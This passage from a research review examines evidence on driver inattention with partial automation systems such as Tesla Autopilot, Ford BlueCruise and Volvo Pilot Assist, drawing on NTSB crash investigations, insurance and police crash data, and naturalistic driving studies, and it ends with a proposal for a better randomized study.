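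In nine of the twelve near-crashes with both functions on, the driver braked hard for a car ahead, and in the other three for a car that was merging or drifting across. Annotators could see a hand on the wheel in all but one of the twelve. The borrowers' most common complaint about ACC was that it slowed late and then braked hard for traffic. In some of these near-crashes, drivers may have stepped in because the car was slow to react, which would be a sign that they were supervising.

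### What near-crashes can stand for

Klauer and colleagues combined crashes with near-crashes because the cars moved in nearly identical ways in both and because 82 crashes were too few for a detailed analysis. This works if near-crashes have the same causes as crashes and differ from them mainly by luck. The evidence is mixed for glances. The 100-Car drivers looked away for longer before crashes than before near-crashes, and their longest glance away was over half a second longer.

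The gap between crashes and near-crashes was wider in the SHRP 2 rear-end events. Victor and colleagues used the share of the six seconds that a driver spent looking away, and the odds ratio for looking away throughout was 13.2 for crashes and 2.8 for near-crashes. The crash figure is very uncertain because the sample had only about 45 crashes. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a near-crash requires someone to notice the danger in time, so drivers who looked up early are more likely to end up in that group. Near-crashes greatly outnumber crashes, so the combined odds ratio is close to the near-crash figure and probably understates the danger of looking away.

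Automation could also change the number of near-crashes per crash. Suppose manual drivers have ten near-crashes per crash. A car with automation brakes gently for most slowing traffic, which prevents many mild near-crashes, but in the rare cases it misses, its inattentive driver reacts too late to avoid a crash. The ratio might then fall to five. If near-crashes were equally frequent in both modes, the crash rate with automation would be double the manual rate, but a study comparing near-crashes would report no difference.

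Counting errors can also go the other way. Researchers often search for near-crashes by looking for hard braking in the car's sensor data. This search can flag a car that brakes abruptly by itself when the driver was in no danger, and it misses a driver's lapse that the automation covers smoothly. The number of near-crashes could therefore stay the same even if both the drivers and the car had changed.

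Near-crashes are more useful for measuring R_A. Researchers could repeat the 100-Car design entirely within automated driving, comparing glances before each event with glances in random clips recorded with the automation on. If drivers were in a long glance in 20% of ordinary clips, a study would need about 80 at-fault events with usable video, and several controls for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk. At the rate in the NHTSA study, collecting that many events would take about 440,000 miles of automated driving with cameras running, or more if some events are not the driver's fault. Fridman's team had about a quarter of that distance with Autopilot on, and GM's much larger logs contain no video. If near-crashes understate the danger of looking away in automated driving, as they appear to in manual driving, the estimate of R_A would be too low.

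## What crash investigations and insurance records show

Federal investigators, who reconstruct individual crashes in detail, have repeatedly found that a driver using partial automation had stopped supervising it. Insurance researchers, who compare crash rates across large numbers of cars, have found no clear evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a benefit or a harm.

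### Four crashes with Autopilot on

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, determines their probable causes and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Between 2017 and 2020 it reported on four crashes in which a Tesla had Autopilot on.

| Crash | Report | What the car hit | Evidence about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | 2017 | Truck crossing the road | Hands detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes on Autopilot |
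| Culver City, California, 2018 | 2019 | Parked fire truck | No hands detected for about 13 of the last 14 minutes |
| Mountain View, California, 2018 | 2020 | Highway barrier that Autopilot had steered toward | Probably playing a game on a phone |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | 2020 | Truck crossing the road | No hands detected for almost eight seconds before the crash |

The NTSB's earlier investigations showed that drivers tend to rely too much on the automation and stop supervising it, according to its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Delray Beach driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash, too soon for a vigilance decrement. His case looks more like the pattern Morando and colleagues found, in which drivers let go of the wheel as soon as Autopilot is on.

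These cars monitored only steering torque, so investigators could not tell from their data where the driver was looking. The 2024 BlueCruise crashes are more informative because a camera recorded where each driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash.

### San Antonio: many short looks at a screen

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise 1.0 hands-free at 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of an interstate in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. The road was straight and lit, the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

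The Ford's driver had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the center screen to a charging station. BlueCruise alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, looking ahead briefly in between. The NTSB gives his total time looking ahead as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.

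BlueCruise issued no alert during those five seconds and classified him as attentive. It alerts drivers after five continuous seconds of looking away, but the timer resets when the system detects a forward look of just 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five without triggering an alert. Gershon's "check behaviors" would avoid alerts in this way, although nobody knows whether this driver was glancing up to satisfy the camera or comparing the map with the road.

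The driver looked away for a total of at least four of those five seconds, a far larger share than the two seconds in six that was associated with doubled risk in the 100-Car study. A count of only the glances longer than two seconds, however, would also have shown nothing unusual in that period.

The car was also unlikely to help him. Above 65 mph, its ACC does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. A driver could use the system for thousands of miles without discovering it, since stopped cars in fast lanes are rare. Fridman's team argued that drivers learn a system's weaknesses by using it, but drivers can learn only the weaknesses that show up often this way.

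The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen. The board concluded that he failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and that his distraction resulted from relying too much on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in hand

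Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise hit a stopped Hyundai on an interstate in Philadelphia. The Hyundai's driver had pulled up behind a disabled Toyota to help, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. NTSB estimated its driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

The camera system classified the driver's gaze as on the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand on what looks like a phone, held up near the steering wheel. BlueCruise could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something in front of it. Glance data from such a camera would have shown her as fully attentive, so drivers who hold a phone in line with the road could make automated driving look safer than it is.

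The board blamed the crash on alcohol impairment, distraction, and overreliance on the automation. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and the distraction probably came from a phone. Speeding also contributed, as did Ford's decision to let the system operate far above the speed limit.

Overreliance is an inference here, and a weaker one than in San Antonio. Investigators never interviewed the driver, could not examine her phone and did not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. Drunk drivers also speed and use phones in cars without automation. To find out whether BlueCruise made the crash more likely, investigators would need to know what she would have done without it.

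Investigators can establish how a crash happened, including how a driver satisfied the monitoring system without supervising the car. They can't tell how often drivers do this, because they start from serious crashes and don't see the trips on which an equally inattentive driver arrived safely or the automation braked in time. The crashes they examine can also leave little evidence. In the San Antonio crash, the module meant to store what the car's sensors detected recorded nothing, and the board could not determine how long the driver's pattern of short glances had lasted.

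### What the board asked for and how Ford replied

The board asked Ford to change driver monitoring in its new cars so that the system adds up short looks away over a longer period, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to limit speeding. In April, the board wrote to NHTSA, which can make such rules, asking it to require effective driver monitoring, standard data recording and automatic crash notification in new cars with partial automation (NTSB, 2026).

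Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford pointed out that the board had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Ford called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. In the San Antonio crash, however, the board had ruled out that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and it was the driver of the stopped Honda who had been drinking. Alcohol therefore does little to explain why the Ford driver didn't respond.

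Ford also noted that BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions work only with emergency braking on. That requirement would not have helped in San Antonio, where emergency braking was on but did not react. The board thinks the cars' emergency braking probably could not have handled either crash. A new federal standard that covers such conditions would have required the Ford in Philadelphia to start braking before impact. If it had been going 45 mph, it would have had to avoid the Hyundai altogether.

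In late March 2026, NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open and planned to review the recommendations, according to Shepardson, a Reuters reporter.

### Claims and crashes for Nissan and BMW

Researchers study how often cars with partial automation crash by comparing them with similar cars that lack it. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, did this in 2021 with insurance claims. Its data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US, according to IIHS (2024).

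Among 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues, those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. Among 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, the same two features were associated with 13% fewer such claims, or 25% fewer when combined with ACC. Adding BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no significant further reduction. The larger reduction with ACC may be due to the better emergency braking system that BMWs with ACC also had.

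The claims include crashes on every kind of road, so minor collisions in parking lots could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, counting only types that partial automation might prevent. She included rear-end crashes only if the study car hit the car ahead, and lane-departure crashes only if the driver wasn't changing lanes, merging or turning. She used odometer readings to measure mileage.

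The comparison cars for rear-end crashes had emergency braking, and those for lane-departure crashes had lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts. Neither group had partial automation. The table gives crash rates as a ratio, so 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile than the comparison cars.

| Cars with partial automation against cars with the emergency feature alone | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
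|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On highways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes than Rogues without it. Something else about those cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference, because they also crashed less on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Headlights may be one reason, since the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights that Nissan sold at extra cost.

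Slow-road crashes are an imperfect control, however, because Cicchino had each car's total mileage but not its mileage by type of road. The Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 73 rear-end crashes on highways and 54 on slow roads, while those with emergency braking alone had 422 and 432. The ratio of highway to slow-road crashes was about 38% higher for the cars with automation, with a rough interval from 5% lower to twice as high. This could mean that the automation doesn't help, or that people who pay for it drive more on highways, in which case the ratio would hide a real benefit.

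### How much these studies could detect

None of these researchers knew whether the automation was on when a crash happened. In the Volvo trial, drivers used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average, depending on the software version. If BMW drivers used their system for 10% of highway miles and it doubled their crash risk while it was on, their overall crash rate would rise by 10%. If it halved their risk, the rate would fall by 5%. The BMW interval runs from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, so it includes both of these changes.

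Super Cruise should be easier to study, since owners who use it have it on for 40% of the miles they drive on eligible roads. Cicchino cites a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues, who found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. More than a quarter of the equipped cars in GM's logs never used the system, though, which would dilute an effect there too. In the same logs, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. This is a favorable sign of smoother driving, but weak evidence of how drivers cope with a hazard the car misses.

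IIHS officials have summarized this evidence differently. In June 2026, Jessica Jermakian, a senior vice president, said of ACC and lane centering that "we don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (quoted in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). A month later, IIHS president David Harkey told WTOP (2026), a Washington news outlet, that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit". In 2024 he compared it to power windows and heated seats.

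Harkey may have meant that a benefit is possible, which is consistent with the wide intervals. The article gives no figures to support a stronger claim, and he also worried that the systems would encourage distraction. Jermakian's statement is closer to the published results if "no benefit" means that researchers have not detected one.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, also called the systems convenience features at the board's meeting on March 31, 2026, according to the Associated Press. This does not independently support the IIHS view, because the board's report relies on Cicchino's study for that conclusion. Cicchino's results also come from early, hands-on systems that Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

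### Miles per crash and federal crash reports

Tesla publishes the number of miles its cars drive per crash, with Autopilot on and with only its safety features active. Drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, and US interstates carried 26% of all miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. Even without driver assistance, cars would therefore go about 2.6 times as far between crashes on interstates as the national average, and about 3.2 times as far as on other roads. Cicchino reports that when Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for highway driving in a 2024 study, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

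Comparing a new car with the national average adds another bias, because the average vehicle on US roads is almost 13 years old and many vehicles lack emergency braking, which roughly halves rear-end crashes. Crash rates also depend on how a crash is defined. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers judged that police would probably have recorded only 22% of 736 crashes reported with automated driving engaged. Those were driverless and test vehicles, but a carmaker's count can differ from police data in the same way.

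Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those in which an airbag deploys or someone goes to a hospital. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had submitted 35, and nine other manufacturers had submitted fewer than ten each.

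These numbers partly reflect how each company finds out about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's data programs do not transmit airbag deployments. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators called. NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. The database also lacks the miles driven with the automation on, so even complete counts would not give a crash rate.

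Police records also contain little information about drivers' attention. In August 2026, IIHS reported that police usually fail to note in crash reports when a driver was talking, texting or otherwise handling a phone. Researchers can use those reports to compare how often cars crash, but they mostly can't tell whether the driver had been looking at the road.

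## What on-road and fleet studies cannot establish

Because police reports rarely record what a driver was doing, most of the evidence about attention comes from cameras and car logs. In *Vehicle-based studies of driving in the real world*, Carsten, Kircher and Jamson (2013) describe using such recordings in field trials, to learn how people drive with a new assistance system and whether it improves their driving, and in naturalistic studies, to describe everyday driving and what happens before a crash. Studies of partial automation describe everyday driving fairly well, but it is harder to show what the automation itself changed, because nobody can record the same minute of driving both with the system on and with it off.

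### Drivers choose when to use automation

Suppose that drivers are inattentive 10% of the time in light traffic and 4% of the time in heavy traffic, whether or not the automation is on, and that they prefer to use it in light traffic.

| | Automated driving | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Share in free-flowing traffic | 80% | 40% |
| Inattention in free-flowing traffic | 10% | 10% |
| Inattention in heavy traffic | 4% | 4% |
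| Inattention overall | 8.8% | 6.4% |

The overall figures give an odds ratio of 1.4, although automation has no effect. The same problem can hide a real effect. If automation raised inattention by a third in both kinds of traffic, but people used it mainly in traffic jams (so that the first row of the table read 40% and 80%), recorded inattention would be 8.5% in automated driving and 8.8% in manual driving.

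Researchers usually respond by comparing similar driving. Reagan and colleagues kept only highway driving above 25 mph, which excludes city streets but still mixes empty highways with crowded ones. Ebel and colleagues included speed and road curvature in their models but had no direct measure of traffic. Comparing drives on the same road segment would be stricter. MIT's recorders log each car's position, so an analyst could compare the same commuter on the same two miles at the same hour, with and without automation. But a driver who uses Pilot Assist on that stretch nine days out of ten probably has a reason for not using it on the tenth, such as rain or roadworks.

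Who uses the automation, as well as when, can skew comparisons between automated and manual driving. Suppose two people drive equally far. One is inattentive 20% of the time in either mode and uses automation for 90% of the driving. The other is inattentive 5% of the time in either mode and uses it for 10%. In their pooled data, 18.5% of automated driving and 6.5% of manual driving is inattentive, although automation changed neither person's behavior. Comparing each driver's automated driving with their own manual driving removes this error.

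Ebel and colleagues couldn't give each driver a separate baseline in their mixed-effects models, because privacy rules kept them from identifying drivers. They gave each trip its own baseline instead, which helps because one person usually drives the whole trip. But they had only about 3.7 touchscreen sequences per trip, so the estimates also depend on comparisons between trips. The models assume that a trip's baseline is unrelated to how much the driver used automation on that trip. That would be false if people both use automation more and look at the screen more on long, relaxed drives.

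None of these methods accounts for a driver who switches the automation on to answer a message. Even when the driver, road and traffic match, the reason for using the system will differ. Researchers can solve this only by randomly assigning when people may use it, as Cooper and colleagues did with their weekly no-automation day. Most of the differences they found between automation and manual driving that people had chosen were absent when they compared automation with manual driving on the assigned days.

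### Nine minutes from ten drivers

The largest odds ratio in the 2024 Volvo paper is for group B, the ten people who borrowed the cars between the two software updates. With Pilot Assist on, their odds of eating, grooming and doing similar tasks were 23.7 times as high in weeks 3 and 4 as in weeks 1 and 2. The analyzed driving with Pilot Assist on in those later weeks totaled about 0.6 hours for the whole group, less than three average highway trips. They spent 24% of that time, or roughly nine minutes, on such tasks, which amounts to about two dozen episodes at the average length of 22 seconds.

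The episodes varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of 59 seconds. The longest must have lasted at least the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, or about 174 seconds. It therefore accounts for at least a third of the behavior behind the odds ratio. Without that meal, the share would still be well above the 1.1% of weeks 1 and 2. The rise could depend on one person, though, and the published figures don't show how many of the ten contributed.

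The confidence interval, 7.18 to 78.0, already reflects much of this uncertainty. Reagan and colleagues rightly allowed for the similarity between observations of the same driver, but the usual methods for doing so tend to produce intervals that are too narrow with only ten drivers.

A standard formula shows why more video of the same people helps so little:

Effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

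n is the total number of clips, m is the number per driver, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between drivers. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.2.

| Drivers | Clips per driver | Total clips | Equivalent number of independent clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |

Collecting ten times as much video from ten drivers adds almost no information, while spreading the original 1,000 clips over 100 drivers provides seven times as much. The formula applies to an average level, such as how often drivers are inattentive with automation on. Differences within drivers are easier to estimate, but the number of drivers still limits precision if automation affects people differently. If the standard deviation of its effect across drivers is ten percentage points, the average from ten drivers has a standard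 error of at least 3.2 points, however long the researchers film them.

Mixed-effects models can represent differences in how drivers respond to automation, but only if researchers let the effect of automation, and not just the baseline, vary by driver. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with each driver left out in turn. This would show when one person accounted for most of a result, as happened with group C's hands-off driving with ACC and the lockouts in the Model 3 trial.

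Fleet data from owners largely avoid the problem of small samples. GM's logs cover thousands of cars, so no single customer can dominate them, but the logs contain no video. A large fleet also doesn't guarantee much automated driving. Mercedes' test fleet yielded only 714 usable touchscreen sequences with both ACC and lane centering on.

### Volunteers on camera

Participants know about the cameras in their cars. Cameras are still less intrusive than the method used in the early 1950s, when, according to Carsten and colleagues, researchers rode along with drivers to study near accidents. A consent form published by the National Academies for SHRP 2, the large US naturalistic study, requested permission to record drivers, including on video, every time they drove. Owners in the MIT project had to accept warning labels on their car windows, and the project's cameras also have microphones (Fridman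 and colleagues).

If the cameras make people equally careful in both modes, the comparison between modes is still fair, although the study understates how inattentive drivers usually are. If people forget the cameras after a week or two, recorded inattention will rise for a reason unrelated to experience with the system. This may be why the Utah drivers almost never texted in their first week but texted more later, in manual driving as well. The effect is hardest to correct for if the cameras influence the two modes differently. For example, a driver who knows that the study is about automation might put the phone away only when the automation is on.

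Participants can also ask the MIT team to delete trips, dates or times. This protects their privacy, but if they tend to remove embarrassing trips, the remaining video makes them look more careful than they were.

These studies also observe only people who volunteer. All 29 of the Volvo drivers had at least some college education, and 17 had taken graduate courses. Borrowers of MIT's cars had to commute on particular highways and pass criminal and driving record checks, so the people most likely to misuse a system may be missing. Weighting the results to match the age and sex of the wider population wouldn't correct for this, because the census doesn't measure carelessness.

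Studies can also exclude participants from the analysis. Reagan and colleagues excluded a tenth member of group C because that driver made no highway trips in the second half of the month. This is reasonable when comparing the two halves, but it means the results describe only drivers who kept making highway trips.

Owners represent users better than borrowers do, but they are still a narrow group. Only about 4% of vehicles registered in the US in 2022 had both ACC and lane centering, according to an estimate that Reagan and colleagues cite. As these functions spread to cheaper and used cars, the drivers who have them will change, and more of them may be people who didn't seek them out.

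### New cars, new software and a new phone law

The Model 3 trial had no manual driving for comparison, so Mueller and colleagues could not separate familiarity with the car from familiarity with Autopilot. In the Volvo trial, researchers could subtract the change in manual driving from the change with Pilot Assist. This works only if familiarity with the car affects both modes equally, and it might not, because a driver who has learned to use the touchscreen may use it only while the car is steering.

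The effects of software updates are also hard to isolate. The Model 3 trial had 12 software versions and 14 drivers, so the researchers could hardly compare versions, and they didn't try. The three Volvo groups differed in software, but also in training, recruitment rules and the year in which they drove. Reagan and colleagues suggest that press coverage of Massachusetts' plans to ban handheld phone use may also have influenced the later groups. The state passed the ban in 2019, and it took effect in 2020, after the last group had finished driving. Group A manipulated a phone, as opposed to just holding one, for 1.1% of its driving time, against 0.4% in group B and 0.5% in group C. That drop might reflect public disapproval of phones rather than the Volvo updates, although group C held a phone far more than the other groups did.

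Researchers could keep the software fixed during a trial, but few drivers may still have that version by the time they publish. Group A drove in 2016 and 2017, and the comparison of all three groups appeared in 2024. Reagan and colleagues sensibly suggest using their data as a benchmark for a less refined version of the system.

Carmakers often send a software update to some cars a few weeks before others. The cars still waiting give researchers a comparison group of the same model, driven in the same season and during the same news coverage. If the carmaker chose the order at random, a change in the rate of attention reminders only in the updated cars would be good evidence that the update caused it.

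### Dark video and errors in coding

Darkness and sunglasses hid the driver's gaze in about a third of the first-stage alerts in the Model 3 trial. In the clips that annotators could code, drivers looked down or over their shoulder 11% of the time in the ten seconds before the alert. The video cannot show how often they did so in the other third. If it was twice as often, the figure for all the alerts would be about 15%.

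Missing data is a bigger problem when events are rare. Mueller and colleagues modeled which behaviors preceded escalated alerts, using only sequences with complete data on hands, eyes and tasks. That left 30 of the 72 escalated sequences for seven predictors, or about four per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. They found that escalation was more likely when drivers spent more time on non-driving tasks. They found no significant link with looking off the road, but with so few cases, the model could easily have missed one.

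Reagan and colleagues excluded video with poor resolution, such as footage of night driving. Drivers are more likely to be drowsy or drunk at night, and both of the fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated happened after dark. The Volvo results therefore mostly describe drivers under easier conditions.

Mueller and colleagues considered precise eye-tracking equipment impractical for their kind of field study. Ebel and colleagues could use eye tracking because the Mercedes cars they studied already had a tracker, which works from light reflected by the eye. Such a tracker can process far more driving than human annotators can, but it makes mistakes. If it briefly loses the eyes during a three-second glance, it records two shorter glances instead of one long one. Ebel and colleagues therefore filled gaps of less than 300 milliseconds when the driver was looking at the same area before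 and after, and discarded sequences with longer gaps.

The tracker correctly identified glances at the touchscreen more than 90% of the time. Even if its error rates are the same with and without automation, the errors shrink a real difference. Suppose that drivers look at the screen 10% of the time with automation and 5% without it, and that a tracker catches 90% of that time but also wrongly counts 2% of the rest. It would record 10.8% and 6.4%, so a doubling would look like an increase of about 70%. Error rates that differ between modes, for example because drivers slouch when the car is steering, could bias the result in either direction. The Mercedes system can't save raw video, so nobody can check the recorded glances afterward.

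Human annotators also make errors, and agreement between them is a limited safeguard. In the Model 3 trial, a second annotator reviewed 30% of the clips and the team's annotation lead reviewed another 10%. A reviewer who can see the first annotator's answer may be inclined to accept it, and the preprint doesn't report how often two people agreed when working independently.

Percentage agreement can mislead when a behavior is rare. If two annotators each mark hands-off driving in 1% of the seconds, they will agree about 98% of the time even if both are guessing. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In this example, 98.5% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.24.

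Annotators can have a high kappa, meaning they agree with one another, and still be wrong. In *eyeNotate*, a paper about a tool for labeling eye-tracking video unrelated to driving, three trained annotators had a kappa of at least 0.9 throughout, but their accuracy fell below 90% on the harder material, partly because of mistakes in the answer key. In the Volvo driving trial, annotators also struggled to tell a driver steering with a knee from one who wasn't steering at all, and IIHS had already had to recode an earlier version of the data.

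### Eyes on the road and minds elsewhere

Even perfect glance data would not show what a driver noticed. For example, some drivers on a test track hit an obstacle while looking at it. Researchers can't stage that kind of event on a public highway.

Memory tests are a safer alternative. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* studied 27 people who drove a simulator both manually and with partial automation, in varying order. The study recorded how they scanned the scene, tested how well they recognized billboards they had passed, and split each drive into two periods to look for change over time.

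Field researchers could copy this by showing drivers still images from the forward camera after a trip and asking which they recognized. A driver who looked ahead for the whole trip but recognized few images might not have been paying attention. The test would be imperfect because people forget things they noticed, and drivers who expect to be tested may focus on memorable objects, such as billboards, instead of traffic.

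### Who holds the recordings

Much of the best video belongs to the MIT project, which is funded by a consortium of companies with an interest in the results. Carrier Management (2019), an insurance trade publication, listed Volvo, Jaguar Land Rover, Toyota and Audi among the consortium's members. Volvo and Jaguar Land Rover made two of the models that MIT lent to volunteers. Toyota was a founding member, and more than 25 organizations have joined since 2015, according to MIT (2025).

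Fridman and colleagues write that full members of the consortium have the right to use the data for proprietary or other internal purposes. MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) reports that Bryan Reimer, the consortium's founder, described it as having published "select outcomes". Readers therefore cannot know how many unpublished analyses exist or what they found. If members were less willing to publish results that embarrassed them, the public record would be too favorable to automation.

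The published papers show little sign of bias in favor of carmakers. The Volvo study reported that drivers became less attentive in a consortium member's car, although Volvo's representatives helped the researchers understand the software updates. The consortium also includes insurers, Consumer Reports and IIHS, which have no reason to protect carmakers. Their interests could bias the choice of topics toward risks, and IIHS helped pay for the Volvo and Model 3 analyses.

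The more practical problem is that outside researchers can't easily check the results, because the video shows participants' faces and can't simply be posted online. Research teams could publish the coded data for each driver without the video and let outsiders view clips on a secure computer. They could also register each planned analysis in advance, so that others could tell when results went unpublished. Reanalysis has changed estimates before. For example, looking away appeared less dangerous when researchers compared each driver in the 100-Car study with the same driver at other times.

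### A design that would do better

A stronger study would start when people collect a new car and would control when they get the automation. The Dutch, Utah and MIT studies have already used most elements of this design separately.

1. Recruit about 130 buyers of the same model and install cameras that work in the dark. For the first month, the automation stays off for everyone.
2. Choose half of the buyers at random to get it from month 2. The others get it from month 5.
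3. Once drivers have the automation, block it on one randomly chosen day in five.
4. Keep filming for a year, with software updates sent out in random order.
5. Code random clips, including night driving, using annotators who can't see whether the automation is on. Two people code a share of the clips independently.

Month 5 is the main test of complacency. By then, both groups know the car and the cameras equally well, but one has used the automation for three months and the other is just starting. If the experienced group looks away more with the system on, familiarity with the car can't be the reason. The figure of 130 is based on an assumed standard deviation of ten percentage points in drivers' inattention, in which case about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

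Comparing whole days on which the system is blocked with whole ordinary days accounts for drivers' choice of when to use it. Suppose drivers are inattentive for 13% of their highway time on ordinary days, when they use automation for 60% of that time, and for 10% on blocked days. The three-point difference is the effect of having automation available. Dividing it by 0.6 gives an increase of five points while the system is on, if drivers are equally attentive during manual driving on both kinds of day. But people who save their messages for the automated stretches will be more attentive in the manual ones, and the five-point estimate will then be too low. The three-point estimate would still be right for the day as a whole, unless drivers postpone messages from blocked days to ordinary ones.

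The software would have to enforce the days without automation, because drivers in the Utah trial sometimes used it on days when they had agreed not to. The study would need a carmaker's help to do this, so it would also need an outside group to hold the data and a prior agreement to publish whatever it found. The participants would still be volunteers, and people willing to give up a feature they had paid for may be unusually patient drivers.

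Even this study would provide little evidence about crashes. If each driver covered 12,000 miles in the year, the total would be about 1.6 million miles, less than half of the 3.5 million needed to detect a 25% difference in crashes and near-crashes. But if a third of those miles were automated, the roughly 520,000 automated miles would give a reasonable chance of detecting whether a long glance doubles the risk of a near-crash while the car is steering.
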